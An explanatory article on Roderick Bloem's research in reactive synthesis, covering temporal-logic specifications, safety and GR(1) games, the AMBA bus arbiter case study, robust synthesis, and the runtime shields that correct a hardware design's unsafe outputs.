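# Roderick Bloem's work on reactive synthesis and how it led to shields for learning agents

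## What is reactive synthesis, and what was Bloem's part in it?

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a reactive system from a logical specification of what the system must do. A reactive system continually reads inputs from its environment and responds with outputs, unlike a routine that computes a square root and then stops. In *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Finkbeiner gives hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers as typical examples. When the construction succeeds, the resulting system meets its specification however the environment behaves, and engineers call it correct by construction.

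Roderick Bloem is a professor of computer science at Graz University of Technology in Austria, which he joined in 2002 after a doctorate at the University of Colorado at Boulder, according to the university's page *Roderick Bloem*. He helped turn reactive synthesis into a working method for hardware. From 2015, he and his colleagues used the same game-solving techniques to build shields, small components that correct another system's unsafe outputs while it runs.

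The better-known technique of verification checks a finished implementation against a specification, whereas synthesis produces the implementation from the specification alone. In his lecture slides *Synthesis*, Bloem sums up the appeal as "Don't do the same thing twice!" An engineer who has already written down everything a circuit must do should not have to write the circuit as well. This argument assumes that the complete specification comes first. *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann, 2018) recommends synthesis to people who believe in writing a complete specification before the implementation, but many engineers do not work that way.

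Verification and synthesis also call for different mathematics. In a finished system only the inputs can vary, so a verifier searches for an input sequence that leads to an error. A synthesis algorithm has to choose the outputs without controlling the inputs, which makes synthesis a game between two players.

### Specifications in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is used to make statements about infinite runs of a system. It has operators for time as well as "and", "or" and "not". G p means that p holds at every step from now on, F p means that p holds now or at some later step, and X p means that p holds at the next step.

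A standard example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource, such as a bus, between several clients. Client 1 raises a request signal r1 and the arbiter answers with a grant signal g1; client 2 has r2 and g2. Here are three things one might ask of the arbiter:

- G ¬(g1 ∧ g2): the two clients never hold a grant at the same time.
- G (r1 → F g1): every request from client 1 eventually gets a grant.
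- G (g1 ↔ X r1): client 1 gets a grant exactly when it will make a request at the next step.

Mutual exclusion, G ¬(g1 ∧ g2), is a safety property. A run that violates it does so after finitely many steps, when both grants are high, and nothing later can repair the run. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) define a formula as a safety property if every run that violates it has some position i such that all runs identical to it up to i also violate the formula.

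The response formula, G (r1 → F g1), is a liveness property: any finite beginning of a run can be extended to a run that satisfies it. A client that has waited a million steps cannot prove a violation, because the grant may come at the next step. Some formulas combine safety and liveness. For example, "r1 stays high until g1 arrives" requires that r1 not drop early (safety) and that g1 eventually arrive (liveness).

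A specification is realizable if some system satisfies it whatever the environment does. This is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only that some run satisfy it. For example, some runs satisfy G (g1 ↔ X r1), but no system can guarantee it, because the arbiter would have to know now whether a request is coming next. Bloem's slides call this sort of specification clairvoyant. Replacing ↔ with → makes the formula realizable, because an arbiter that never grants anything satisfies it.

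A system may be unable to meet its requirements even when they don't call for foresight. Suppose the arbiter must grant each request in the step it arrives but must never grant two requests in the same step. It can't obey both rules when the two clients make requests at once. In the lecture course *Reactive Synthesis*, Piterman (2022) states that a system must be causal, meaning that each output depends only on the inputs so far, and that it must handle every input sequence.

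A realizable specification can still allow a circuit that isn't sensible, because synthesis guarantees only what the formulas state. Finkbeiner points out that a circuit can satisfy mutual exclusion and the response formulas for both clients while ignoring their requests, by alternating the grant between them forever.

### Church's problem and the cost of solving it

The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957. In a tutorial, Thomas describes the goal as finding a finite-state procedure that turns any input sequence into an output sequence, letter by letter, so that the two sequences together satisfy a given specification. Church's specification language was S1S, a logic that quantifies over points in time and sets of those points.

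Two solutions came in the late 1960s. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber treated the problem as an infinite game between the system and its environment. Michael Rabin used automata on infinite trees. He represented a system's behaviour as a tree that branches on the possible inputs, then asked whether an automaton built from the specification accepts any tree. Piterman regards the two approaches as effectively the same and says researchers still use them. Both solved the problem only in principle, because the translation from S1S to automata is non-elementary, which means that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its complexity. Larry Stockmeyer wrote in his 1974 thesis that any search for an efficient algorithm was "foredoomed".

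LTL was a computationally easier starting point. In the early 1980s Clarke and Emerson, and separately Manna and Wolper, synthesized programs from temporal specifications by reducing the task to satisfiability, which in effect assumes that the environment cooperates. In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner treated the environment as an adversary. Their method translates the LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine that accepts a run if it visits certain states infinitely often, and then translates that automaton into a deterministic one. The automaton must be deterministic because each sequence of moves in a game has to lead to a single position. Each translation can increase the size exponentially, so the final automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

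No algorithm can avoid this running time in general, because LTL realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in 2EXPTIME, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the length of the input and p is a polynomial. 2^(2^5) is about four billion, and 2^(2^10) has 309 digits. Checking a finished system against an LTL formula needs only polynomial space (PSPACE), and Finkbeiner notes that the use of this kind of verification grew quickly in the hardware industry at about the same time.

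According to *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, the theorem led the field to see synthesis as "hopelessly intractable", and many people never tried it on a system of any size. In hindsight that was an overreaction, because the theorem concerns the worst formulas that LTL can express, and hardware specifications need not look like those. By 1998 Asarin, Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis had a quadratic algorithm for games with a few simple goals, such as "always p" or "p infinitely often". Still, Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann describe decades with little work on synthesis, followed by a flurry from about 2005. In *Automatic Synthesis for Complex Software Systems*, an article from the German research centre CISPA, Theobald (2025) writes that synthesis is feasible for simple programs but that suitable techniques for complex software are still missing.

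### Solving a safety game

The game has a finite set of states and a starting state. In each round, the environment picks an input, the system sees that input and picks an output, and a transition function δ gives the next state from the current state, the input and the output. The rounds go on forever. A strategy determines the system's output in each situation, and a winning strategy satisfies the specification whatever inputs the environment picks. A winning strategy is already an implementation, and adding memory to hold the current state of the game turns it into a circuit.

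In his slides, Bloem solves the game for the response formula G (r → F g) and gets a program with two states. In state q0, the program outputs g = 0 and moves to q1 if it reads a request. In q1, it outputs g = 1 and returns to q0, whatever it reads.

Whether a specification is realizable can depend on who moves first. A system that sees the current input before choosing its output can satisfy "the output always equals the input" by copying, but the same specification is unrealizable if the system must choose first. The system moves first in Finkbeiner's version of the game. In Bloem's papers the environment moves first, and the example below depends on that order.

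In a safety game the system wins if the play stays in safe states forever. To find out where it can do so, one works backwards with an operator called the controllable predecessor. For a set of states S,

CPre(S) = { s : for every input i there is an output o with δ(s, i, o) in S }.

These are the states from which the system can force the play into S in a single round. The algorithm starts from the safe states and shrinks the set:

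1. Let W₀ be the set of all safe states.
2. Let Wₖ₊₁ be the intersection of Wₖ with CPre(Wₖ).
3. Stop when Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ.

Wₖ contains exactly the states from which the system can keep the play safe for at least k more rounds. The sets can only shrink and the game is finite, so the process ends. The final set is the winning region, the set of states from which the system has a winning strategy. Piterman proves this in his lectures. From any state in the final set, the system can answer every input with an output that leads back into the set, so it can stay there forever. Conversely, the system can always move from a winning state to another winning state, so by induction the algorithm never removes one.

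The resulting strategy is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state and input. According to Bloem, Chatterjee and Jobstmann, computing it takes time linear in the number of edges of the game graph. The double exponential blowup comes from translating LTL formulas into games, so it doesn't arise for safety properties that an engineer already has as a small deterministic automaton.

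*Shield Synthesis*, the 2015 paper by Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues that introduced shields, uses a three-state example to show what the algorithm is for. The states are r0, r1 and rx, and only rx is unsafe. The example has one input bit, i, and one output bit, o. From r0, the play stays in r0 if o = i and moves to r1 if o ≠ i. From r1, one value of i leads to rx and the other does not, regardless of o. Once in rx, the play never leaves.

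W₀ is the set of safe states, {r0, r1}. From r0, every choice of input and output leads to r0 or r1, so r0 belongs to CPre(W₀). From r1, the environment can pick the input that leads to rx whatever the system outputs, so r1 is removed and W₁ = {r0}. In the next round, r0 remains because the system can stay there by always setting o equal to i. So W₂ = W₁, the algorithm stops, and the winning region is {r0}.

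State r1 is safe, but the system has already lost there, because the next input alone determines whether the play reaches the unsafe state rx. The system's only mistake is the move from r0 to r1. A device that acted only at rx would be too late, so shields watch for moves out of the winning region.

### Who contributed what

The best-known practical result of the revival is GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1). It covers specifications of the form "if all these assumptions hold infinitely often, then all these guarantees hold infinitely often". Bloem is listed first on *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, the journal article on the subject, but its five authors appear in alphabetical order, and other people developed the core algorithm.

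Kesten, Piterman and Pnueli published the solution to the underlying game in 2005, in a paper about comparing systems. Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar turned it into a synthesis method, which they published in 2006 under the title the journal article later used. Pnueli (2006) named only Piterman and Sa'ar as co-workers in an invited talk that November, *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*.

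Bloem worked on related problems before GR(1). He had worked with Barbara Jobstmann and Andreas Griesmayer on program repair as a game, and with Jobstmann he had implemented an algorithm for full LTL that avoids the computationally demanding step of making automata deterministic. Prosyd, a European project on property-based system design that ran from 2004 to 2007, supported both Pnueli's work and the journal article.

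In 2007 Bloem, Jobstmann, Piterman, Pnueli and others published two papers that applied the method to hardware, with case studies and generated circuits. Jobstmann, Galler, Weiglhofer and Bloem published a third that year on Anzu, a tool that implements the method. The journal article, which appeared as a preprint in 2011 and in print in 2012, combines this work. A note on its title page lists the papers it is based on, which are the three from 2007 and the 2006 paper, which Bloem did not co-author.

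## How does GR(1) synthesis work, and what did it achieve on real hardware?

A GR(1) specification makes the system's duties conditional on how the environment behaves. Its winning condition has the form

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ),

where GF p means that p holds infinitely often. Each pᵢ is an assumption and each qⱼ a guarantee, and all of them are Boolean conditions on the current state. The system wins a play if every guarantee holds infinitely often, or if some assumption holds only finitely often.

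Initial conditions and safety requirements are rules of the game rather than parts of this formula. Bloem and colleagues give each player one formula for the legal starting values and another for the legal steps. In each round, the environment picks an input that its step formula allows, and then the system picks an output that its own step formula allows. A player with no legal move loses. In the arbiter example, a move that raises both grants is illegal, so mutual exclusion doesn't have to be a goal. The controllable predecessor CPre works as before, except that it now considers only legal moves.

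Many useful properties must be rewritten to fit GR(1). For example, the response formula G (r → F g) is not of the form GF q, but an extra bit can record whether a request is waiting, and the guarantee becomes "infinitely often, no request is waiting". The same method works for any property that a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise. The automaton's state becomes extra variables, its transitions become step rules, and its accepting states become a GF condition. The engineer supplies automata that are already deterministic, so the algorithm avoids the two exponential translations of general LTL synthesis. But GR(1) can't express several separate conditions of the form "if this keeps happening, that keeps happening".

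Most patterns common in industrial specifications can be expressed despite this restriction. In 2015 Maoz and Ringert, in *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns*, checked 55 patterns that earlier researchers had identified as common. They could translate 52 into GR(1), with at most three extra Boolean variables per pattern. The other three have no deterministic Büchi automaton.

Their running example is a Lego forklift that must stop its wheels when it detects an obstacle and must keep delivering cargo. A hostile environment could keep an obstacle in front of the forklift forever, so the engineers add the assumption that obstacles block it at most twice between two stations.

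### Three nested loops

A safety game needs only one loop, but a GR(1) game needs three, one inside the other. For each guarantee qⱼ the algorithm computes a set

Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [ (qⱼ ∧ CPre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ CPre(Y) ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ CPre(X)) ].

Here ν means "start with all states and shrink until nothing changes", and μ means "start with no states and grow until nothing changes". The sets Zⱼ start with all states and shrink, as with ν. ⋁ᵢ is the union over all assumptions, and the index j+1 returns to 1 after the last guarantee.

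The innermost loop, over X, collects the states from which the system can either wait forever in states where pᵢ is false or reach a state that one of the other two terms covers. If the system waits forever, the assumption pᵢ fails and the system wins.

The middle loop, over Y, handles progress. Its first layer contains the states where qⱼ holds and the play can continue, together with the states where the system can wait for them. The next layer adds states from which the system can force the play into the first layer, and so on. Since Y starts empty and grows one layer at a time, every state in it has a finite layer number. The system therefore reaches qⱼ after finitely many steps down through the layers, unless it can wait forever at one of them.

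The system has to reach each guarantee repeatedly, so the outer loop, over Z, removes every state from which the system cannot reach qⱼ and then continue towards the next guarantee. The states that remain form the winning region.

### A worked example: ready and serve

Suppose the input r means "ready", the output b means "serve", and the step rule allows serving only when the input is ready. The reachable states (r,b) are then (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). The assumption is GF r and the guarantee is GF b.

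The legal moves here don't depend on the current state, so CPre(S) contains either every state or none. It contains every state exactly when S includes (0,0), the only legal answer to r = 0, and at least one of (1,0) and (1,1).

Z starts with all states and Y with none. State (1,1) enters the first Y because b is true there. State (0,0) enters through the waiting term because r is false and the system can stay at (0,0) while r remains false and move to (1,1) when r becomes true. State (1,0) stays out because r is true and b is false. The first Y is therefore {(0,0), (1,1)}.

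From (1,0), the system can force the next state into that set, so the second Y contains all three reachable states. Z therefore never shrinks, and the system wins from all three.

Dropping the assumption amounts to replacing r by "true" in the waiting term, so the system is never allowed to wait. The first Y contains only (1,1). The system cannot force a move to (1,1), because the environment may choose r = 0, so Y stops growing and Z shrinks to {(1,1)}. In the next round of the outer loop, (1,1) drops out too, since the system cannot force a return to Z from there. The winning region is empty, which is correct because the system cannot serve if the environment is never ready.

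### What the computation costs

Bloem and colleagues show that the algorithm takes O(mnN²) symbolic steps, where m is the number of assumptions, n the number of guarantees and N the number of states. Each symbolic step computes CPre once for a whole set of states, stored as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact data structure for Boolean functions. Running the three loops naively would take a number of steps cubic in N, but starting each inner loop from values computed in earlier rounds makes the number quadratic.

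The running time is quadratic in N, the number of states, but N grows exponentially with the number of variables. A game with 30 Boolean variables has about a billion states. GR(1) synthesis is still one exponential better than the worst case for LTL, and BDDs often stay far smaller than the sets they represent.

For games stored as ordinary graphs, Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2016), in *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games*, gave an O(mnN^2.5)-time algorithm, which is faster than the earlier one when the graph has many edges. They also proved lower bounds that depend on conjectures. The bound for sparse graphs assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how slow any algorithm for logical satisfiability must be. In October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which also disproves the strong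 version, as Lance Fortnow explained that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The sparse-graph bound therefore can't be based on that hypothesis any more, though it might still follow from a weaker conjecture about orthogonal vectors. The bound for dense graphs depends on a separate conjecture about Boolean matrix multiplication.

### From stored sets to a circuit

While solving the game, the program saves each layer of Y and each set X. These saved sets supply the strategy. The system keeps a counter j for the guarantee it is currently pursuing, and it has three kinds of move:

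- If qⱼ holds, it moves to any state in the winning region and advances the counter.
- If the current state first appeared in a higher layer of Y, it moves to a lower layer.
- If the current state belongs to a saved set X and the matching assumption pᵢ is false, it stays in that set.

Either the counter advances forever and every guarantee recurs, or the system eventually waits forever on an assumption that has failed.

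In the ready/serve example, the system at (1,0) must move to the first layer, so it serves if the next input is ready. At (0,0) it must stay in {(0,0), (1,1)}, so it again serves as soon as the input is ready. At (1,1) it has just served and may make any legal move.

The 2011 preprint has two mistakes that matter to anyone implementing this. Its transition formulas swap the superscripts for assumptions and guarantees. The accompanying code gets these right, but its last loop, which builds the waiting moves, starts at layer 2 instead of layer 1. In the example, this second mistake would let the system alternate between (0,0) and (1,0) forever, never serving the input even though it is ready infinitely often.

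The strategy usually permits several outputs in the same situation, but a circuit has to produce exactly one. The program takes the output bits one at a time and computes the situations in which each bit may be 1 and those in which it may be 0. If only one value is possible, the circuit must produce it. If both are possible, or if the situation lies outside the winning region and can't arise, the program can pick whichever value makes the logic smaller. Because the outputs can depend on one another, it substitutes the function it chose for that bit into the strategy before moving to the next.

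Flip-flops store the counter and the previous inputs and outputs. None of this memory is necessary for the ready/serve game, because a wire from r to b satisfies the specification.

### Why the system must not win by breaking its own rules

One could also read a specification as a plain implication: if the environment meets all its requirements, including its initial and safety rules, then the system meets all of its own. Bloem and colleagues show a problem with this reading using an example with one input x and one output y. The environment must keep x at 1 and must make x and y equal infinitely often. The system must keep y equal to x and must make y equal to 0 infinitely often.

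No system can meet the guarantee while both sides obey their safety rules, because y then stays at 1 forever. The specification is still realizable under plain implication. The system can always set y to the opposite of x, which breaks its safety rule immediately but ensures that x and y are never equal, so the environment's assumption fails and the implication holds.

Strict realizability prevents this by requiring the system to obey its safety rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own. The example is then unrealizable, which tells the engineer that something is wrong with the specification. The GR(1) game enforces the strict reading automatically because it contains no illegal moves. An engineer who wants plain implication instead can add two flags that record whether each side has kept its rules so far.

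The two readings also differ when both sides are bound to fail. Suppose the environment must increase x at every step but can't let it exceed 10, and the system must increase y at every step but can't let it exceed 5. The specification is realizable under plain implication because the environment eventually fails, but it isn't strictly realizable because the system fails first.

### The AMBA arbiter

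The main test on hardware was the arbiter for the Advanced High-performance Bus (AHB), part of the AMBA standard from the chip designer ARM. The bus connects up to 16 masters, such as processor cores, with up to 16 slaves, such as memories, and the arbiter controls which master may use the bus. Masters can request locked accesses that no other master may interrupt, including bursts of four transfers and of unspecified length.

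The specification has four assumptions and eleven guarantees. One assumption is that the slaves signal "ready" infinitely often, because otherwise the bus would lock up. One guarantee is fairness, which means that every master infinitely often either isn't requesting the bus or owns it. The rule that no other access may start during a locked four-transfer burst required an automaton with six states. Bloem and colleagues left out some features of the standard, such as longer bursts and letting a slave split a burst.

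Synthesis took a few seconds for 2 masters, about an hour and a half for 10, and 21 hours for 12. Most of this time went into building the strategy, particularly reordering BDDs to keep them small. Computing the winning region, which is enough to determine whether a specification is realizable, took only a small fraction of the time.

The size of the circuits was a bigger problem. For one master, the synthesized arbiter was about as large as a manual one. For ten masters it was about a hundred times larger, while the manual design hardly grew. The generated arbiter still worked when the team connected it to manually written masters and clients. It served the masters in turn because the strategy cycles through its guarantees.

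Bloem and colleagues argue, however, that the specification is short, readable and much easier to modify than an implementation in Verilog, a hardware description language. They report that ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in a preliminary version. This evidence is anecdotal, as they acknowledge, and the helpdesk staff presumably already knew the protocol well. They are more persuasive when they say they doubt they would have arrived at a complete and consistent specification without the synthesis tool. Mistakes showed up quickly, either as an unrealizable specification or as a circuit that behaved nonsensically, although finding the cause was hard.

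The wording of the specification accounted for some of the synthesis time and circuit size. In *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010) rewrote it with nine assumptions and twelve guarantees. They added a signal for the type of transfer, which the first version had ignored, and this made two auxiliary variables redundant. Synthesis time and gate count both fell by about an order of magnitude. They also synthesized compact circuits for the bus master and slave. Such a large gain from rewriting alone is good news for GR(1), but it also means that engineers have to know which formulations suit the algorithm.

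Better wording doesn't remove the growth with the number of masters. Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov (2014), in *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study*, point out that an arbiter for n + 1 masters is very similar to one for n, so the steep increase is a defect of the approach. They synthesized a component that serves a single master and passes a token to its neighbour. A ring of any number of copies is correct. The component has 14 states and took about an hour to synthesize. This method differs from solving one large GR(1) game, and it required them to adapt the specification to the ring.

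### Anzu, its successors and robots

Anzu, the 2007 tool, takes a GR(1) specification divided into assumptions and guarantees. Godhal and colleagues write that it produces both a BDD representing a set of possible implementations and a circuit. RATSY, from 2010, lets users draw the specification's automata and helps them debug unrealizable specifications. Jtlv, also from 2010, is a more general Java framework for writing verification algorithms, and the published code for the three loops uses it. Later GR(1) tools include Slugs and Spectra.

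Hadas Kress-Gazit, David Conner and their colleagues also used the GR(1) algorithm to produce robot controllers, including one for cars that search for a parking space on their own. The synthesized part makes the discrete decisions, and conventional continuous control moves the vehicle. The division into assumptions and guarantees suits robotics because designers often need assumptions about a robot's surroundings anyway, as with the forklift.

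### Where the tools stand in 2025 and 2026

The annual reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, compares tools on a shared set of problems. It began with safety specifications and added full LTL in 2016. It is a poor guide to GR(1) tools. *Data, scripts, and results from SYNTCOMP 2024* (2024) lists tracks for LTL, LTL on finite runs and parity games (which many LTL tools solve internally), but none for GR(1).

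For full LTL, the tool Strix dominated for years. In 2024 SemML, which adds machine learning to the automata-based method, won the tracks for deciding realizability, according to the paper *SemML*. In 2025 ltlsynt won, solving 1,297 of 1,586 problems, two more than SemML. The tools had an hour and 160 GB of memory for each problem.

Language models have since outperformed both. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a language model generates a Verilog circuit from the specification, or an environment strategy if it classifies the specification as unrealizable. A model checker then tests the answer and returns a counterexample if it is wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of counterexamples. With its reasoning switched off, it solved only 123. The model checker proves each accepted circuit correct, so the user has the same assurance as with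 a circuit that is correct by construction. The comparison doesn't equalise computing resources, because the language models ran at their highest reasoning settings.

The same experiments included tasks that required circuits to work for any number of clients, the problem behind the 2014 token ring. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 38 of these 57 tasks with feedback. The assurance is weaker here because the checker tested each design only up to a maximum size and could not prove it correct for all sizes.

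Industry has made only limited use of reactive synthesis, which *Natural Synthesis* attributes partly to a lack of tools that scale to industrial systems. Researchers still choose GR(1) when they want predictable running time. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) considers only GR(1) because its synthesis takes polynomial time. It uses strict realizability and works with Spectra. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) and *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) appeared a month earlier. Bloem also still works with GR(1), and in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, Maderbacher and Bloem (2025) use it and its triple fixpoint in work on systems with infinitely many states.

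## Why did Bloem's group move from synthesizing whole systems to synthesizing shields?

In the 2015 paper that introduced shields, Bloem and colleagues named two obstacles to synthesizing a whole system. The engineer needs a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the design itself, and the computation scales poorly. A run for a 12-master arbiter, for example, had taken 21 hours. Bloem and colleagues had already acknowledged in their article on GR(1) that a synthesized system may also do anything once the environment breaks an assumption.

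Verification can also be impractical, because a model checker may run out of time on a large design, and a company that buys a component from another firm may have no source code to check. A shield guarantees only a few critical properties and leaves the rest to a design built by other means. Much of the method came from the group's earlier work on broken assumptions.

### Recovering from broken assumptions

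Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, use a small arbiter to show how badly a synthesized system can behave after an assumption fails. The arbiter must grant each request at the next step and never grant both clients at once. Its specification assumes that the clients never make requests together. Synthesis can produce a machine that, if they do so even once, never grants a request again. This machine is still correct, because the specification requires the guarantees only if the assumption holds.

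In 2009 Bloem, Greimel and colleagues proposed in *Synthesizing Robust Systems* to count the errors of both the system and its environment. A system is k-robust if its errors never exceed k times the environment's errors plus a constant. They compared three implementations of the same arbiter. One could make errors forever after a single pair of simultaneous requests, one was 2-robust and one was 1-robust. The 1-robust implementation always grants one of the two requests. Their algorithm finds the smallest k by solving a "ratio game", in which each move carries a penalty for each player and the system minimises the ratio between the two totals. The user has to set the penalties and choose the state from which counting resumes after an error, such as the initial state.

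The 2012 work extended this idea to GR(1) specifications. It added two bits that record whether either side has broken a safety rule, and a winning condition that allows the system infinitely many errors only if the environment also makes infinitely many. With these additions, synthesis time for 10 clients rose from 0.81 seconds to nearly an hour, and the generated Verilog grew from 1,072 lines to 90,215.

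Broken liveness assumptions are harder to handle because nobody can detect the failure at any particular moment, as the group had described in *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness* (2010). In the journal article *Synthesizing robust systems*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) required the system to fulfil as many guarantees as possible even when these assumptions fail. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) set out four goals for dealing with assumptions and argued that every approach they reviewed missed at least one.

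Robust synthesis improved how systems behave after a failure, but it still needed a complete specification and scaled even worse. For shields, Bloem and colleagues kept the idea of counting errors, but the design took the place of the unreliable environment. The shield must stop interfering soon after each of the design's errors.

### What a shield has to do

A shield reads the design's inputs and outputs and produces the final outputs. It has to meet two requirements:

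- Correctness: the design and shield together satisfy the critical properties, even when the design alone violates them.
- Minimum interference: the shield changes an output only if necessary, and as little as possible.

Without the second requirement, a traffic-light shield could ignore the controller and show red in every direction forever. The engineers want to keep the controller's other good behaviour, most of which nobody has written down as properties.

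The same shield must work for any design, so the synthesis algorithm doesn't take the design as input, and the design's size doesn't affect the computation. Bloem and colleagues suggest this could also simplify certification, because an assessor could certify the shield instead of the design it protects.

Other researchers had enforced properties at runtime, but in ways that don't suit hardware. Fred Schneider's method halts a program when it violates a property. Jay Ligatti and colleagues used edit automata, which suppress or insert actions. Yliès Falcone and colleagues buffered actions and released them once the execution had proved safe. A circuit has to produce an output in every clock cycle, so its shield can't halt it, add or remove steps, or wait for the next input before correcting a wrong output.

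Shielding is related to supervisory control, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s for systems such as manufacturing lines. Their supervisor keeps a system within its specification by disabling as few of the controllable events as possible. It acts before an event occurs, whereas the 2015 shield replaces an output the design has already produced.

### Building a shield for a traffic light

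Bloem and colleagues use a crossing between a highway and a farm road as their example. The controller reads a signal p, which is 1 when an emergency vehicle approaches, and outputs a colour for each road. The output gr means green for the highway and red for the farm road. The shield must enforce three properties:

1. The output is never gg.
2. If p = 1, the output is rr.
3. The output never changes from gr to rg, or back, without passing through rr.

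Properties 1 and 2 concern only the present moment, so a truth table is enough to define a shield that enforces them. If h is 1 when the highway has a green light and f is 1 when the farm road does, the corrected outputs are h′ = ¬p ∧ h and f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f. This shield has three gates and no memory.

Property 3 requires memory. The three properties form an automaton with states H (highway green), F (farm road green) and B (both red), plus an error state. The construction takes five steps.

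To build the violation monitor, the algorithm solves the safety game for the critical properties and treats any output that leaves the winning region as a violation. In the traffic example, H, F and B are all winning states, so only forbidden outputs are violations.

After a violation, the monitor continues from all the states that an allowed output could have led to. This is a subset construction, in which each state of the monitor represents a set of states of the original automaton. Later outputs narrow the set. The monitor reports another violation only if the new output is wrong from every state in the set, a policy that Bloem and colleagues call "innocent until proved guilty".

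The monitor also has a counter that is set to k when a violation occurs and then counts down to 0. The resulting shield is k-stabilizing, meaning it may deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps, including the step of the violation. If a second violation occurs before this recovery period ends, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the properties but no longer limits its deviations.

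The **validity monitor** checks any properties that engineers have already proved about the design. If the design breaks one anyway, the shield may behave arbitrarily. This freedom can make the shield smaller, but it brings back the weakness that the group had criticised in GR(1) synthesis. None of the 2015 experiments used this option, and the 2017 journal version leaves it out.

**Deviation monitor.** This has two states, which record whether the shield's last output matched the design's.

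The algorithm combines the monitors with an automaton for all the properties to form a product game. The environment now picks both the design's input and the design's output, and the shield picks the final output. The violation monitor reads the design's output, while the property automaton reads the shield's. A state is safe if the final outputs satisfy the properties and the shield has deviated only during recovery periods or in fail-safe mode. Because k is a fixed number, minimum interference can be expressed this way as a safety property.

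The algorithm starts with k = 1 and solves this safety game. A winning strategy is the shield. If there is none, the algorithm increases k by one and tries again.

For the traffic light, the tool produced a 1-stabilizing shield in a fraction of a second. The shield leaves every allowed output unchanged and replaces every forbidden one with rr.

To test the shield, Bloem and colleagues planted two bugs in an existing controller. In their simulation, the farm road has green at step 6, and the controller switches directly to gr at step 7. Only rg and rr are allowed from state F when p = 0, so the shield replaces gr with rr. Its monitor then continues from both states F and B, because a correct controller could have produced either rg or rr.

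At step 8 the controller outputs gr again. That would be wrong from F but is allowed from B, so the monitor drops F and moves to H. The actual lights are both red at this point, so the shield can pass gr on. It could also have passed on rg if the controller had returned to that, because rr can precede either green phase. If the shield had chosen rg at step 7, it would have had to intervene again at step 8 to put a red phase before gr.

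The other bug appears at step 12, when an emergency vehicle approaches and the controller turns the farm road green. The only legal output is rr, so the monitor tracks only one state.

### How well the method scales

Constructing a k-stabilizing shield takes time

O(k² · 2^(2|R|) · |V|⁴ · |R|²),

where |R| is the number of states in the combined automaton for the properties to enforce, and |V| is the corresponding number for properties already proved. The exponential factor is 2^(2|R|). It comes from the subset construction, since an automaton with |R| states has 2^|R| sets of states, and the bound squares the number of game states to cover all possible edges. |R| can itself multiply with each added property.

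Bloem and colleagues stress-tested their shield tool on nine sets of guarantees from the AMBA arbiter. Guarantees 1 to 3 gave an automaton with 12 states and took 0.1 seconds. Guarantees 1, 2, 3 and 5 gave 18 states and took 242 seconds. Three of the nine sets ran for more than an hour without a result. The 242-second run was slow compared with full GR(1) synthesis, which took only a few seconds for a two-master arbiter, but the shield tool was an unoptimised Python prototype.

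Bloem's group argued that the time-outs should not matter in practice, because critical property sets are usually much smaller and often consist of simple invariants. That is plausible for rules like "never both green" but less convincing for bus protocols, since one of the sets that timed out contained only three guarantees. Size may not have been the problem either, since one set that timed out had 12 states, fewer than the 18-state set that succeeded, though it had more output signals. In 2017 the group reported that no k-stabilizing shield exists for any of the three sets, so the earlier tool had presumably been trying ever larger values of k in vain.

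A correction can leave the shield and the design out of step. This happened with guarantee 3, which forbids a new access during a locked four-transfer burst. Bloem and colleagues gave an arbiter a bug that made it miscount the transfers and start the next burst one step early. The shield blocked the start, but the arbiter carried on as if the burst had begun, and the two were back in step only after the arbiter had finished the suppressed burst. The shield kept the bus safe, but that burst was lost. The shield's automaton uses no signal specific to one master, so the same shield would also work for an arbiter with 12 masters.

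The group also tried ten common LTL patterns, replacing "eventually" with a deadline where necessary. For one pattern, extending the deadline from 12 to 16 steps raised the synthesis time from 5.4 to 377 seconds. Another took only 34 seconds with a deadline of 256 steps. The difference depends on how many states the monitor has to track after an error.

### When the shield cannot promise to recover

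Suppose a device must select channel 1 or channel 2 at the first step and may never switch. If the design selects neither at first, the shield has to pick one. If the design then selects the other channel and stays on it, the shield must overrule it forever, so no value of k is large enough. The traffic light doesn't have this problem because rr can be followed by any safe output.

Laura Humphrey, Bettina Könighofer, Robert Könighofer and Ufuk Topcu proposed admissible shields for such cases in 2016. Bettina Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues included them in the 2017 journal version. When a shield can guarantee recovery, an admissible shield recovers in the fewest possible steps. Otherwise, it picks a correction that would end the deviation soonest if the design cooperated. It always enforces the safety properties, but may have to deviate forever if the design doesn't cooperate.

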